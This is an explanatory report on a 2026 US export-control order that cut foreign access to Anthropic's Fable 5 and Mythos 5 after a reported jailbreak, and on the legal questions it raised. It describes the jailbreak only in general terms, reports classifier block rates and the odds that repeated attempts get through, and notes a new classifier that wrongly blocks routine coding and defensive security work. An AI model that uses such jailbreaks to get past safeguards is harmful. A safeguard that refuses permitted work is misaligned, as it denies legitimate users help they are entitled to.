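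Anthropic could have continued to serve a Canadian with a green card. Some news reports slightly overstated the restriction by saying the order limited the models to American citizens. But the exception for green card holders would have made compliance harder, since Anthropic would have needed evidence of immigration status as well as citizenship.

The order took effect immediately and applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Business customers added to the difficulty because an American company may employ people of many nationalities. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for all customers.

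Anthropic chose to cut off Americans as a way of complying with Lutnick's order, which did not require this, but it seems to have had little alternative that evening. With several months' notice, it could perhaps have introduced identity checks like those banks use, though these would have cost money and reduced users' privacy.

### The administration's account and Anthropic's account

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration, gave the government's side on X the day after the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, he said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had reported the jailbreak, and that Amodei declined the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the government then issued the export control "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic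 had fixed the problem.

Other officials spoke anonymously. One told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*). A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that Anthropic had initially dismissed the jailbreak as "not a real issue". A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

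Anthropic responded on the night of the order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the vulnerabilities minor and already known, and says that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. The government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence. Anthropic wrote that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a fair and open procedure based on legislation and technical evidence.

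The company also says that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, gives some support to this. In it, people close to the matter say that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable and approved it for launch a few days earlier.

#### Whether Anthropic refused to act

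*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve the issue. The two accounts are partly compatible, because Amodei could have declined to withdraw the model without refusing to fix the flaw. Security experts told the Financial Times that a fix would take weeks. If they were right, an instruction to fix the model or withdraw it within 90 minutes could be met only by withdrawing it.

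#### How serious the flaw was

Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8 all found the same vulnerabilities. All the models it tested could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much less capable than Fable.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also describes the capabilities in the Amazon report as not cutting-edge. Anthropic seems to have the stronger case on this point, although its first statement did not mention the exploit code, and it later called the incident "a borderline case" for its safeguards.

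The government's better argument was about the risk of a larger breach. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so only the safeguards keep the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities. An official could reasonably see a small breach as a sign that someone would soon find a larger one. Anthropic replies that its classifiers have a wide safety margin and that the Amazon researchers got only into this margin. Nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable by 30 June, which is reassuring, but the public had been able to use the model for only about three days.

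Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. Sadden reports that he denied that a phone call was the reason for the order and said it followed "our evaluation of the risks". Kessler said such assessments came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. But Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is accurate, it is hard to see how CAISI's work could have justified an emergency order, unless officials thought even very strong safeguards were inadequate for this model.

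#### What the order was for

Officials gave different accounts of what would end the dispute. One told the Financial Times that fixing the jailbreak could be enough. Another told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

An export control is also an odd remedy for a jailbreak, because an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreigner can, and the letter left Anthropic free to keep serving Americans. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, called export controls "very poorly suited" to the purpose.

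The order would make more sense if officials were worried about China. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that the administration acted partly because it suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. His account relies on one anonymous source. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

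Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is another possible motive for the order. Sacks and the White House denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the denial harder to believe by writing on X that every passing day proved his department right to have thrown the company out.

### How the restrictions ended

More than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the order and adopt a new process for assessing AI risks, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, but the talks had stalled by the next day. Members of Congress also questioned the order. The *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office and dated 18 June, describes the order as apparently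 "a significant new application" of export control powers.

On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the restrictions. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. Bove reports that over 100 organisations were approved, all US-based companies or federal agencies. Lutnick could change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained restricted.

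Mythos came back first, even though it had fewer safeguards and the Amazon researchers had tested Fable. Officials could check a list of Mythos customers, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable. Because Lutnick named organisations, they also did not have to sort their staff by nationality.

He removed the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. According to Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick based the decision on a new evaluation of the risk of diversion and on Anthropic's promises to:

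- look for security risks and report them;
- work with the government on how it releases current and future models;
- disclose any malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos.

Lutnick reserved the right to restore the requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners could use Mythos, even though it no longer needed a licence to supply them.

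#### The new safeguards

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique in the Amazon report. CyberScoop quotes a block rate of 99.9 percent, while Anthropic's post gives over 99 percent. The difference matters because an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once at a 99 percent block rate, and about a 10 percent chance at 99.9 percent.

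Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic keeps customer data for 30 days partly to detect and stop people who misuse the model. The company says the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Both figures cover only this technique, so they are weak evidence of how well Fable resists other jailbreaks.

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When this happens, Fable notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. A programmer who wants help repairing a login page, for example, might get a worse answer because the classifier mistakes the request for an attempt to break into one. Security professionals had already complained that Fable blocked much of their routine defensive work. If other models could already find the same vulnerabilities, the change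 made Fable less useful to these users for a rather small gain in safety.

#### Anthropic's commitments to the government

Anthropic also published its own commitments. When it develops a model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, it will give designated government partners early access to the model and its safeguards so they can test both before broad release, and it will provide staff to help with the tests. The company also promised to tell officials promptly about significant jailbreaks, share its threat reports with them before publication, and supply computing power for government testing and research.

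Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although the published commitments do not give the government a veto. He can still restore the licence requirement, so Anthropic has a strong reason to wait for his approval next time.

Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed scale has four criteria:

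1. how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
2. how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
3. how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
4. how easily someone could discover or obtain it.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first criterion. In June the two sides had no agreed scale of this kind, which may help explain why they disagreed so sharply about a finding both had seen.

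### The Legion lawsuit

A customer brought the only court case that could have tested the order. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company asked the court to set the order aside and said it would also seek an injunction to block enforcement in the meantime. Lutnick was among the defendants. Anthropic was not a party, and publicly thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter.

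Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable and that the order went beyond ECRA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion also argued that Fable and its outputs were informational materials, which a separate US statute on emergency economic powers protects from certain controls.

The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes Legion's description of the harm as "immediate, irreparable and existential". That is hard to accept at face value, because Legion had been able to use Fable for about three days, its competitors lost the model at the same time, and Anthropic's other models were still available. Legion could still have a legitimate complaint about losing a tool it had paid for, with no notice and no stated reason.

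Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, so no judge ruled on whether the order was lawful, and the next company to receive such a letter will have to raise the same questions again. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

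### What the order established

The Commerce Department set a precedent by using a letter to one company, rather than a published rule, to get an AI model already on sale withdrawn. The letter did not bind OpenAI or Google, even though Jassy and Anthropic had both told the government that the problem was not specific to Anthropic's models.

BIS had already sent such letters about chips, and the AI Diffusion Rule had classified certain model weights as controlled technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still calls it "unprecedented" for the government to extend export controls to models and to providing access to them. The control on access is the more significant change, because Anthropic's customers never received the weights.

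The order went through fewer checks than an ordinary licence application. The State, Defense and Energy departments review those applications, but Kessler told Congress that "is-informed" letters do not need their formal approval. He said this one had no interagency review. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the administration increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President George W. Bush, called it "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

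Kessler said he expected the government to develop more rules on the release of advanced models. For now, he pointed to President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which set up a voluntary process for government testing before release. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

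Other developers cannot easily tell what would lead BIS to use those tools. A chipmaker can calculate a chip's TPP before selling it to find out whether it needs a licence. Lutnick set no comparable threshold for models, and nearly every model can be jailbroken in some way.

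## Whether a model is a controlled item and using it remotely is an export

The legal case for the June order rests on four premises:

1. An AI model is an item under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).
2. Letting a foreigner use the model over the internet is an export of that item.
3. The powers that Commerce Secretary Lutnick cited extend to every foreigner in the world.
4. No procedural or constitutional limit stands in the way.

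If any of these claims is false, the government had no legal authority to make Anthropic cut off all its foreign users. No court ruled on the order, so the best evidence is the law's wording and how officials and judges have read it in similar cases.

### Models as technology

A model has to be software or technology to be an item, because it is not a physical good. ECRA defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Model weights fit this definition fairly well, because nobody can run the model without them.

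But information counts as technology only if it is necessary for making or using some item, as the plans for a centrifuge are for building one. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick did not identify the items for which Fable and Mythos are necessary. He could answer that the weights are necessary to use the model's own software, which seems right. He could also say that the models help people make hacking tools, but that argument is weaker because a skilled programmer can make such tools without Fable. Most technology entries on the Commerce Control List are narrower still, covering only what is "required" for a listed item, meaning the part that is peculiarly responsible for its controlled performance.

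This objection limits what officials can do with the existing list, but it doesn't take weights outside the EAR, which also cover unlisted items. BIS can require a licence for unlisted items by letter.

#### Classification 4E091

BIS gave model weights their own entry, 4E091, on the control list in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. JD Supra quotes the entry as covering "parameters" of AI models trained with 10^26 or more operations. A developer running 10,000 Nvidia H100s at 40 percent of their rated speed would need about 290 days to reach that threshold.

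The entry required a licence for exports to every country, and officials would have reviewed applications with a presumption of denial, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The rule made an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries, such as Japan and Germany, if they met certain conditions.

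The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to control model weights because a thief could copy them and send them anywhere instantly. It considered weights more valuable than a model's architecture, which developers often publish and competitors can reverse engineer more easily than they can train new weights. The rule exempted open-weight models. It also imposed "no new restrictions" on using models through apps and APIs. BIS presented this as an advantage because people around the world could keep using the most advanced models while the weights stayed in secure places.

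Morrison Foerster reports that BIS did not remove 4E091 until 19 November 2026, so the entry was still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Harvard Law Review says he was unlikely to use this route because BIS had already rescinded the rule, but BIS had only promised, in May 2025, not to enforce it. Lutnick would have had to break that promise to use the entry, and he would have gained control only of the weights.

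Since 4E091 was removed, model weights have had no entry of their own, so most are now probably unlisted (EAR99) items. If so, a developer could send a frontier model's weights to an ordinary company in Paris without a licence. It would still need a licence to send them to a company on the Entity List or to a missile programme in certain countries, and BIS could impose a wider requirement by letter at any time. In June a Canadian could not use Fable even for help with an essay, but since November, oddly, no standing rule seems to stop an American developer from sending the weights of a comparable model to Canada.

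#### The file and the service

Lutnick's letter covered the "models", not their weights. According to Mayer Brown, this would be the first time the Commerce Department had treated a model itself as controlled technology. "Model" could mean either the file of weights or the running service. The government is probably right that the file is an item, but Anthropic's customers never receive it. They use the service, which is not a commodity, software or technology. The government therefore has to explain how using the service transfers the file, or at least the technology in it.

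### Remote use as an export

Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as expanding laws about transferring technology to cover "the mere usage" of models. The legal argument depends partly on where the user is.

If a user in Toronto asks Fable a question, Anthropic sends an answer out of the United States, but the weights stay on its servers. If the same person is in Boston, nothing needs to leave the country, so the government has to rely on the deemed-export rule to treat the use as an export. That rule applies only if there is a *release* of technology or source code, such as a conversation or an inspection that reveals the technology to a foreigner.

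Harvard Law Review argues that use of Fable doesn't meet this test. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that neither is "potential access" to technology. A Fable user sees only the answers, not the weights, the architecture or the source code.

Lutnick clearly took a broader view of what counts as an export. Axios quotes his second letter, which allowed Anthropic to "export" Mythos to approved organisations without a licence, although they were only going to use it. Yet the main requirement in the first letter, as News Times quotes it, mentions exports and transfers but not use. Anthropic described it as an order to suspend "all access". A letter can require a licence for an export but can't change what counts as one, so Anthropic could have kept serving foreigners and argued that it was exporting nothing. If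 a court had disagreed, those responsible could have faced up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each wilful violation, which is probably why the company did not try.

#### The advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014

BIS had considered remote use before. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes three advisory opinions, which are answers to companies that ask how the rules apply to them:

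- In 2009 BIS concluded that a company renting out computing capacity is not the exporter when a customer uses that capacity to produce data and then exports the data.
- In 2011 it concluded that such a company doesn't need deemed-export licences for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data on its network.
- In 2014 it concluded that letting customers use software in the cloud is not an export of the software, as long as they don't download it.

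The 2014 opinion is the closest to Fable. Latham & Watkins credits it with helping the hosted software industry grow quickly, because companies did not have to treat every customer interaction as a possible export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* adds that BIS's position depended on foreign users not receiving any code, licence key or controlled technology.

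Each opinion answered a question about particular facts. BIS never intended the opinions as a complete set of rules for the cloud, and it can change its position. But Lutnick was contradicting advice that his own department was still publishing. Mayer Brown points out that companies relied on the opinions widely and that they were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

AI models also differ from the software BIS had in mind. A hosted spreadsheet mostly rearranges the customer's own numbers, whereas Fable can write technical information the customer did not have. Under the 2014 opinion, using Fable does not export Fable, but the opinion is less clear on whether an answer from Fable could itself be an export.

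The opinions also offer little help to Anthropic's foreign researchers. The 2011 opinion was about IT staff who could see customers' data, but some of Anthropic's researchers work directly with the company's own weights. Giving them access to the weights is probably a release of technology, so the part of the order covering them was the strongest. It was also potentially the most harmful. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could keep out some of the people needed to fix the flaw and make it harder for American developers to hire foreign talent.

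#### Copying a model through its answers

The government's best reply may involve *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another. A Chinese developer could send Fable millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign developers of extracting abilities from its models this way. Harvard Law Review predicts that the government will argue that access that lets users copy a model's abilities is equivalent to release.

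The article answers by comparing distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the compiled form. An expert can sometimes do this, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. If the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make remote use of a model one.

This answer is good for the user in Boston but weaker for one in Beijing, because sending object code abroad is an export. Even so, the user in Beijing receives none of Fable's code. Distilling a model also requires a very large number of answers, so the risk of distillation is a better reason to restrict bulk use by suspicious accounts than to deny a student help with an essay.

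BIS's AI Diffusion Rule described AI models as "software programs" but put their weights in the technology group of the control list. This is a problem because, if the weights were object code software, even giving a copy to a foreigner in Boston would not be a deemed export. The domestic part of the government's order therefore works only if weights are technology.

#### Answers as exports

Rozenshtein suggests a different theory, under which some of a model's answers are technology. The control list already covers some technology for developing intrusion software, with an exclusion for reporting vulnerabilities. If Fable writes controlled design information for such software and sends it to a user in Moscow, technology has left the United States, and the government doesn't need to show that the user gained access to the weights.

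This theory supports a much narrower control than the one Lutnick imposed. It would cover certain answers about hacking, but not essays or recipes. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick's letter did not mention particular outputs or identify the controlled items they would help to make. It also argues that answers Fable has not yet written are at most "potential access".

There could also be a dispute about who the exporter is. Under the 2009 opinion, the customer who exports the results of a computation is responsible, not the company that owns the computers. This defence seems fairly weak for Anthropic, which provides much more than computing power because its model writes the answer.

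If Anthropic's safeguards reliably block dangerous answers, there is little to control under this theory. Rozenshtein therefore thinks the case for a complete ban depends on whether the safeguards work, the factual question Anthropic and the government disagreed about.

#### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS power over remote use. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill would extend ECRA to a foreigner's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

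Under this definition, a Canadian in Boston who uses a model on a server in Virginia would have remote access to it. The law alone would not require anyone to get a licence, because BIS would still have to decide which items, users and uses to restrict.

The Senate has not passed the bill. wtfvote.us' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) lists no action on the Senate version since it went to the Banking Committee on 17 December 2025. The House also passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The current bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless the Senate acts first.

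Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as evidence that BIS does not yet have this power. The bill's sponsors agree, and Senator Dave McCormick said that under current law BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreigners use advanced chips remotely. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that two weeks after the June order, House members introduced another bill, the Cloud Security Act, on the same assumption that the controls still did not cover renting chips.

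This evidence is weaker than it looks, because courts usually give little weight to what a later Congress thinks an earlier law means, and the sponsors were mainly worried about rented chips. BIS's conduct is stronger evidence. Its only general rule on models, written in 2025, did not restrict API access. When it restricted rented computing power in November 2026, it did so by controlling shipments of chips according to their intended use. If BIS had been confident that remote use was an export, it could have required a licence for the rentals.

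### Powers to restrict every foreigner

Lutnick relied on section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which deals with emerging technologies, and on section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which deals with military intelligence. Neither seems to support the whole order.

#### Emerging technologies

Section 4817 requires a regular process in which several government departments identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Officials must consider how far foreign countries have developed a technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and how well the controls would limit its spread. The process must include public notice and a comment period.

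The Commerce Secretary must then establish appropriate controls on the technologies identified. The section specifically allows interim controls, such as informing a person that an export needs a licence, so Lutnick was entitled to use a letter. He was probably also entitled to apply it worldwide, because the section requires controls on embargoed countries at a minimum and doesn't limit which other countries can be covered.

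However, the government has not published any finding that identifies frontier AI models under this process. In 2018 BIS asked the public about 14 broad categories that might contain emerging technologies, including AI, but that request did not amount to identifying a technology. Lutnick also sent the letter without interagency review.

The government could argue that Congress allowed interim controls because some threats can't wait for a long process. That is sensible policy, but the text applies them to technologies that officials have already identified. The Secretary can impose interim controls before writing a regulation, though he does not seem able to skip the identification.

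BIS had already relied on this section for published rules. In 2022, for example, it controlled two semiconductor materials and some chip-design software as emerging and foundational technologies. The Miami Herald cites an export control expert who says the department had never used this power before, which may be true of interim controls by letter.

#### Military intelligence

Section 744.22 restricts exports that would support military intelligence in listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It covers the intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of a country's armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. Under paragraph (b), BIS can tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports because there is an unacceptable risk that the items will reach such an organisation.

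This section doesn't require officials to identify an emerging technology first, and it applies to items not on the control list. Mayer Brown thinks the reported hacking abilities of Fable and Mythos provide a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. However, the firm knows of no precedent for requiring a licence on these grounds for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

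The government can reply that location and nationality are easy to disguise. A GRU officer could open an account in Germany or pay someone there to do it. This would be a strong argument for a worldwide licence requirement on model weights, because one careless recipient in Germany could pass the whole model to Russia. BIS used similar reasoning for 4E091. The argument is less persuasive for API access, because a user can't pass on the model itself and Anthropic can close a suspicious account.

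The argument also gives little reason to cover foreigners in the United States, as Lutnick's order did. A British nurse in Chicago is not obviously more likely than an American to let the GRU use her account. An order limited to the listed countries would have been much easier to defend. It might also have changed little, because Anthropic had already barred companies under Chinese control from its services in 2025.

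Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that BIS ordinarily uses letters of this kind to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers who may be involved in weapons programmes, and often follows them with a broader public restriction. The Anthropic letter named two products but no customers, and BIS had not followed it with a public rule on models by early December.

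#### Other powers Lutnick could have used

Section 744.6 of the EAR can apply whether or not remote use is an export. It prohibits Americans from knowingly supporting military intelligence in the listed countries without a licence, and support can include performing a service. If Anthropic knew that a GRU unit was using Fable, BIS could probably require a licence for the service, even though Anthropic had transferred no technology. But it would be hard to apply this section to a Canadian student's use of the model.

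A Harvard Law Review article considers whether the Treasury Department's sanctions powers would have worked better. American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, and the statute behind them, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, covers many kinds of transactions besides exports. But the Act also contains the protection for "informational materials" that Legion invoked in its lawsuit, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the letter Lutnick sent. The article concludes that no single set of powers clearly supports the order.

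### Limits on the government

Anthropic and its customers could have good arguments on all these points and still lose in court. Most federal agencies must follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires public comment on new rules and lets courts overturn decisions that are arbitrary or contrary to law. ECRA exempts most export control decisions from these provisions.

Judges can still hear a claim that an official acted entirely outside the law, but it is very hard to win. The Supreme Court compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass in football in a 2025 case about nuclear waste. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that ECRA did not allow officials to put it on the Entity List over alleged human rights abuses. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing because the company had not shown a clear violation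 of the statute.

The best objection to the order is probably that using a model is not an export, but the government can at least argue that "release" includes it. The objection that the government failed to identify frontier models under section 4817 might work better in court, because the statute sets out a specific process. Legion filed its case in Washington, so the *Changji Esquel* decision would have applied.

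Anthropic would have had more protection if the government had tried to punish it. Civil penalties under ECRA require notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and in a criminal trial the judge would have to decide what "export" means. But Anthropic could have used these protections only by defying the order first.

Constitutional claims also remain available. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the same appeals court ruled that the government should have given Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, the unclassified evidence against it and a chance to respond before making it sell its American wind farms. Anthropic received only verbal evidence and 90 minutes. But a court might distinguish the cases because Ralls lost property it already owned, and American courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreigners.

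#### Free speech and encryption

In the 1990s the American government required licences to export encryption software and treated posting it on the internet as an export. The court cases that followed are the closest precedents for a free-speech challenge to controls on AI models.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled in his favour by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas. It also objected that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and barred courts from reviewing the result.

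The court then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and the ruling never became binding precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also said that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. Because the rules had changed, the court sent the case back without deciding whether the old ones were unconstitutional.

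These decisions don't easily apply to model weights. Programmers read and write source code, but no one can read an argument in billions of weights. The government could also argue that it is regulating what the model does, such as finding ways into other people's computers.

The case for protecting a model's answers is stronger, because Fable's users read them in ordinary language. Americans have a constitutional right to receive information, even from foreign governments, and foreigners living in the United States generally have free-speech rights too. Foreigners abroad mostly do not, so Legion would have had to rely on its own rights rather than those of its Canadian developers. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they did.

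If the answers do count, the order would be vulnerable for much the same reasons as the encryption rules. Lutnick's letter did not explain what Anthropic had to do to get a licence, and it applied "until further notice". ECRA's exemption from ordinary court review helps the government defend its procedures, but the exemption could hurt it here because the lack of review was one of the California judges' objections.

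#### Cases that end without an answer

Defense Distributed spent years seeking a ruling on similar questions, as the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023) recounts. In 2012 the company posted files that let people make plastic guns with 3D printers. The next year, the State Department warned the company that it might have exported technical data without permission. The company took the files down. It sued in 2015, but the courts refused to suspend the controls while the case continued.

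The State Department settled in 2018 and agreed to let the company release the files, but the parties were soon back in court. In 2020 new rules moved control of such files from the State Department to the Commerce Department, and in 2023 the Texas judge dismissed the speech claims because the State Department no longer regulated the files. More than a decade after the files first went online, he had not decided whether the controls violated the company's free-speech rights.

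The encryption cases and the Legion lawsuit also ended after the government relaxed its restrictions. Legion had its model back and little reason to keep paying lawyers, but it might have been able to continue its case. The Texas judge accepted that the State Department had not changed its rules in response to the lawsuit, because it had published them before the company sued over them. Lutnick, by contrast, lifted the June order a week after Legion sued and reserved the right to restore it. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit over the No Fly List after he had been removed from it, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back.

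#### Retaliation

Anthropic had a potential First Amendment claim whether or not its models are speech, because the amendment also prohibits officials from punishing a company for its opinions. Just Security notes speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had some sympathy for this argument in Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the judge called the government's record for labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk "slim" and found that officials had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech. In September 2026, a different court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law.

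Retaliation would be harder to prove for the June order. The Commerce Department, not the Pentagon, issued it after a report from one of Anthropic's own investors, and lifted it within three weeks. Anthropic had the best evidence and the strongest claim, but it chose not to sue and so never presented them to a judge. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) thinks that cooperating with the government may have worked faster than a lawsuit, which is probably right.

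### Requirements for a lasting rule

The government's weakest premise is that using a model remotely is an export, followed by the claim that the powers Lutnick cited cover every foreigner. It has a stronger case for treating weights as technology. The limits on court review also help the government by making the order hard to challenge, but they do not make it lawful.

A published rule could fix some of these problems. BIS would first have to define which models the rule covers. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary category for items that BIS wants to control before settling on a permanent entry. BIS used this category in January 2020 for certain AI software that analyses satellite images, and required a licence to export it to any country except Canada. A similar entry for frontier models would give all developers the same notice.

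BIS would also need a better test than the amount of computing power used in training. A threshold of 10^26 operations is easy to check, but it gives the same result for Fable and Mythos, which share an underlying model and differ in their safeguards. A test of how well a model finds and exploits software flaws would be closer to the government's concern, but harder to apply, because the result depends on who does the testing and how hard they try to get around the safeguards.

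A new entry on the control list would still cover only transfers of the model. To control remote use, BIS would probably need Congress to pass something like the Remote Access Security Act. BIS could try to redefine "release" without Congress, but it would then have to withdraw the 2014 opinion and explain why the new definition doesn't also cover other hosted software. Mayer Brown warns that the reasoning behind the June order could extend to many AI-driven cloud products, particularly security tools that look for software flaws.

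A rule based on the risk of military intelligence should name the countries and users that create the risk. If the rule relied on section 4817 instead, the government would have to identify the technology through the required process and take public comments. Developers would also need time to set up identity checks. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has updated its privacy policy so that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, which could make it easier to comply with a future order without shutting down the model for everyone.

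Finally, the rule should give a developer reasons for a refusal, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal to a court. ECRA doesn't require all of this, but these protections would give the rule a better chance of surviving a free-speech challenge.

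## Government review before a model is released

When Commerce Secretary Lutnick sent his letter to Anthropic, the US government was already planning a process for reviewing models before release. Within two weeks, it used an improvised version of that process on OpenAI's next model. China has had a stricter system since 2023, though for different reasons.

### Four ways to hold back a model

News reports often say that a government has "blocked" a model. This can mean four different things:

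- A *legal ban* forbids a release, and no official can permit it. Since February 2025, for example, the European Union has prohibited the sale of AI systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Neither the United States nor China seems to have banned a frontier model in this way.
- A *licence requirement* forbids a release without permission. Lutnick's June order imposed one on foreign access to Anthropic's models, and China's registration of chatbots works much like one.
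- A *request backed by a threat* leaves the developer legally free to refuse, but officials can make refusal costly. The clearest case is OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026.
- A *voluntary delay* is the developer's own decision. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests after finding that its hacking abilities could reach the level the company calls critical, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

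A developer can try to challenge a ban or a licence requirement in court, but a government request is much harder to challenge because the only formal decision is the developer's own.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to design a voluntary review with AI developers. The three agencies had to consult White House cyber and science officials and the part of the Commerce Department that contains CAISI, the government's AI testing centre.

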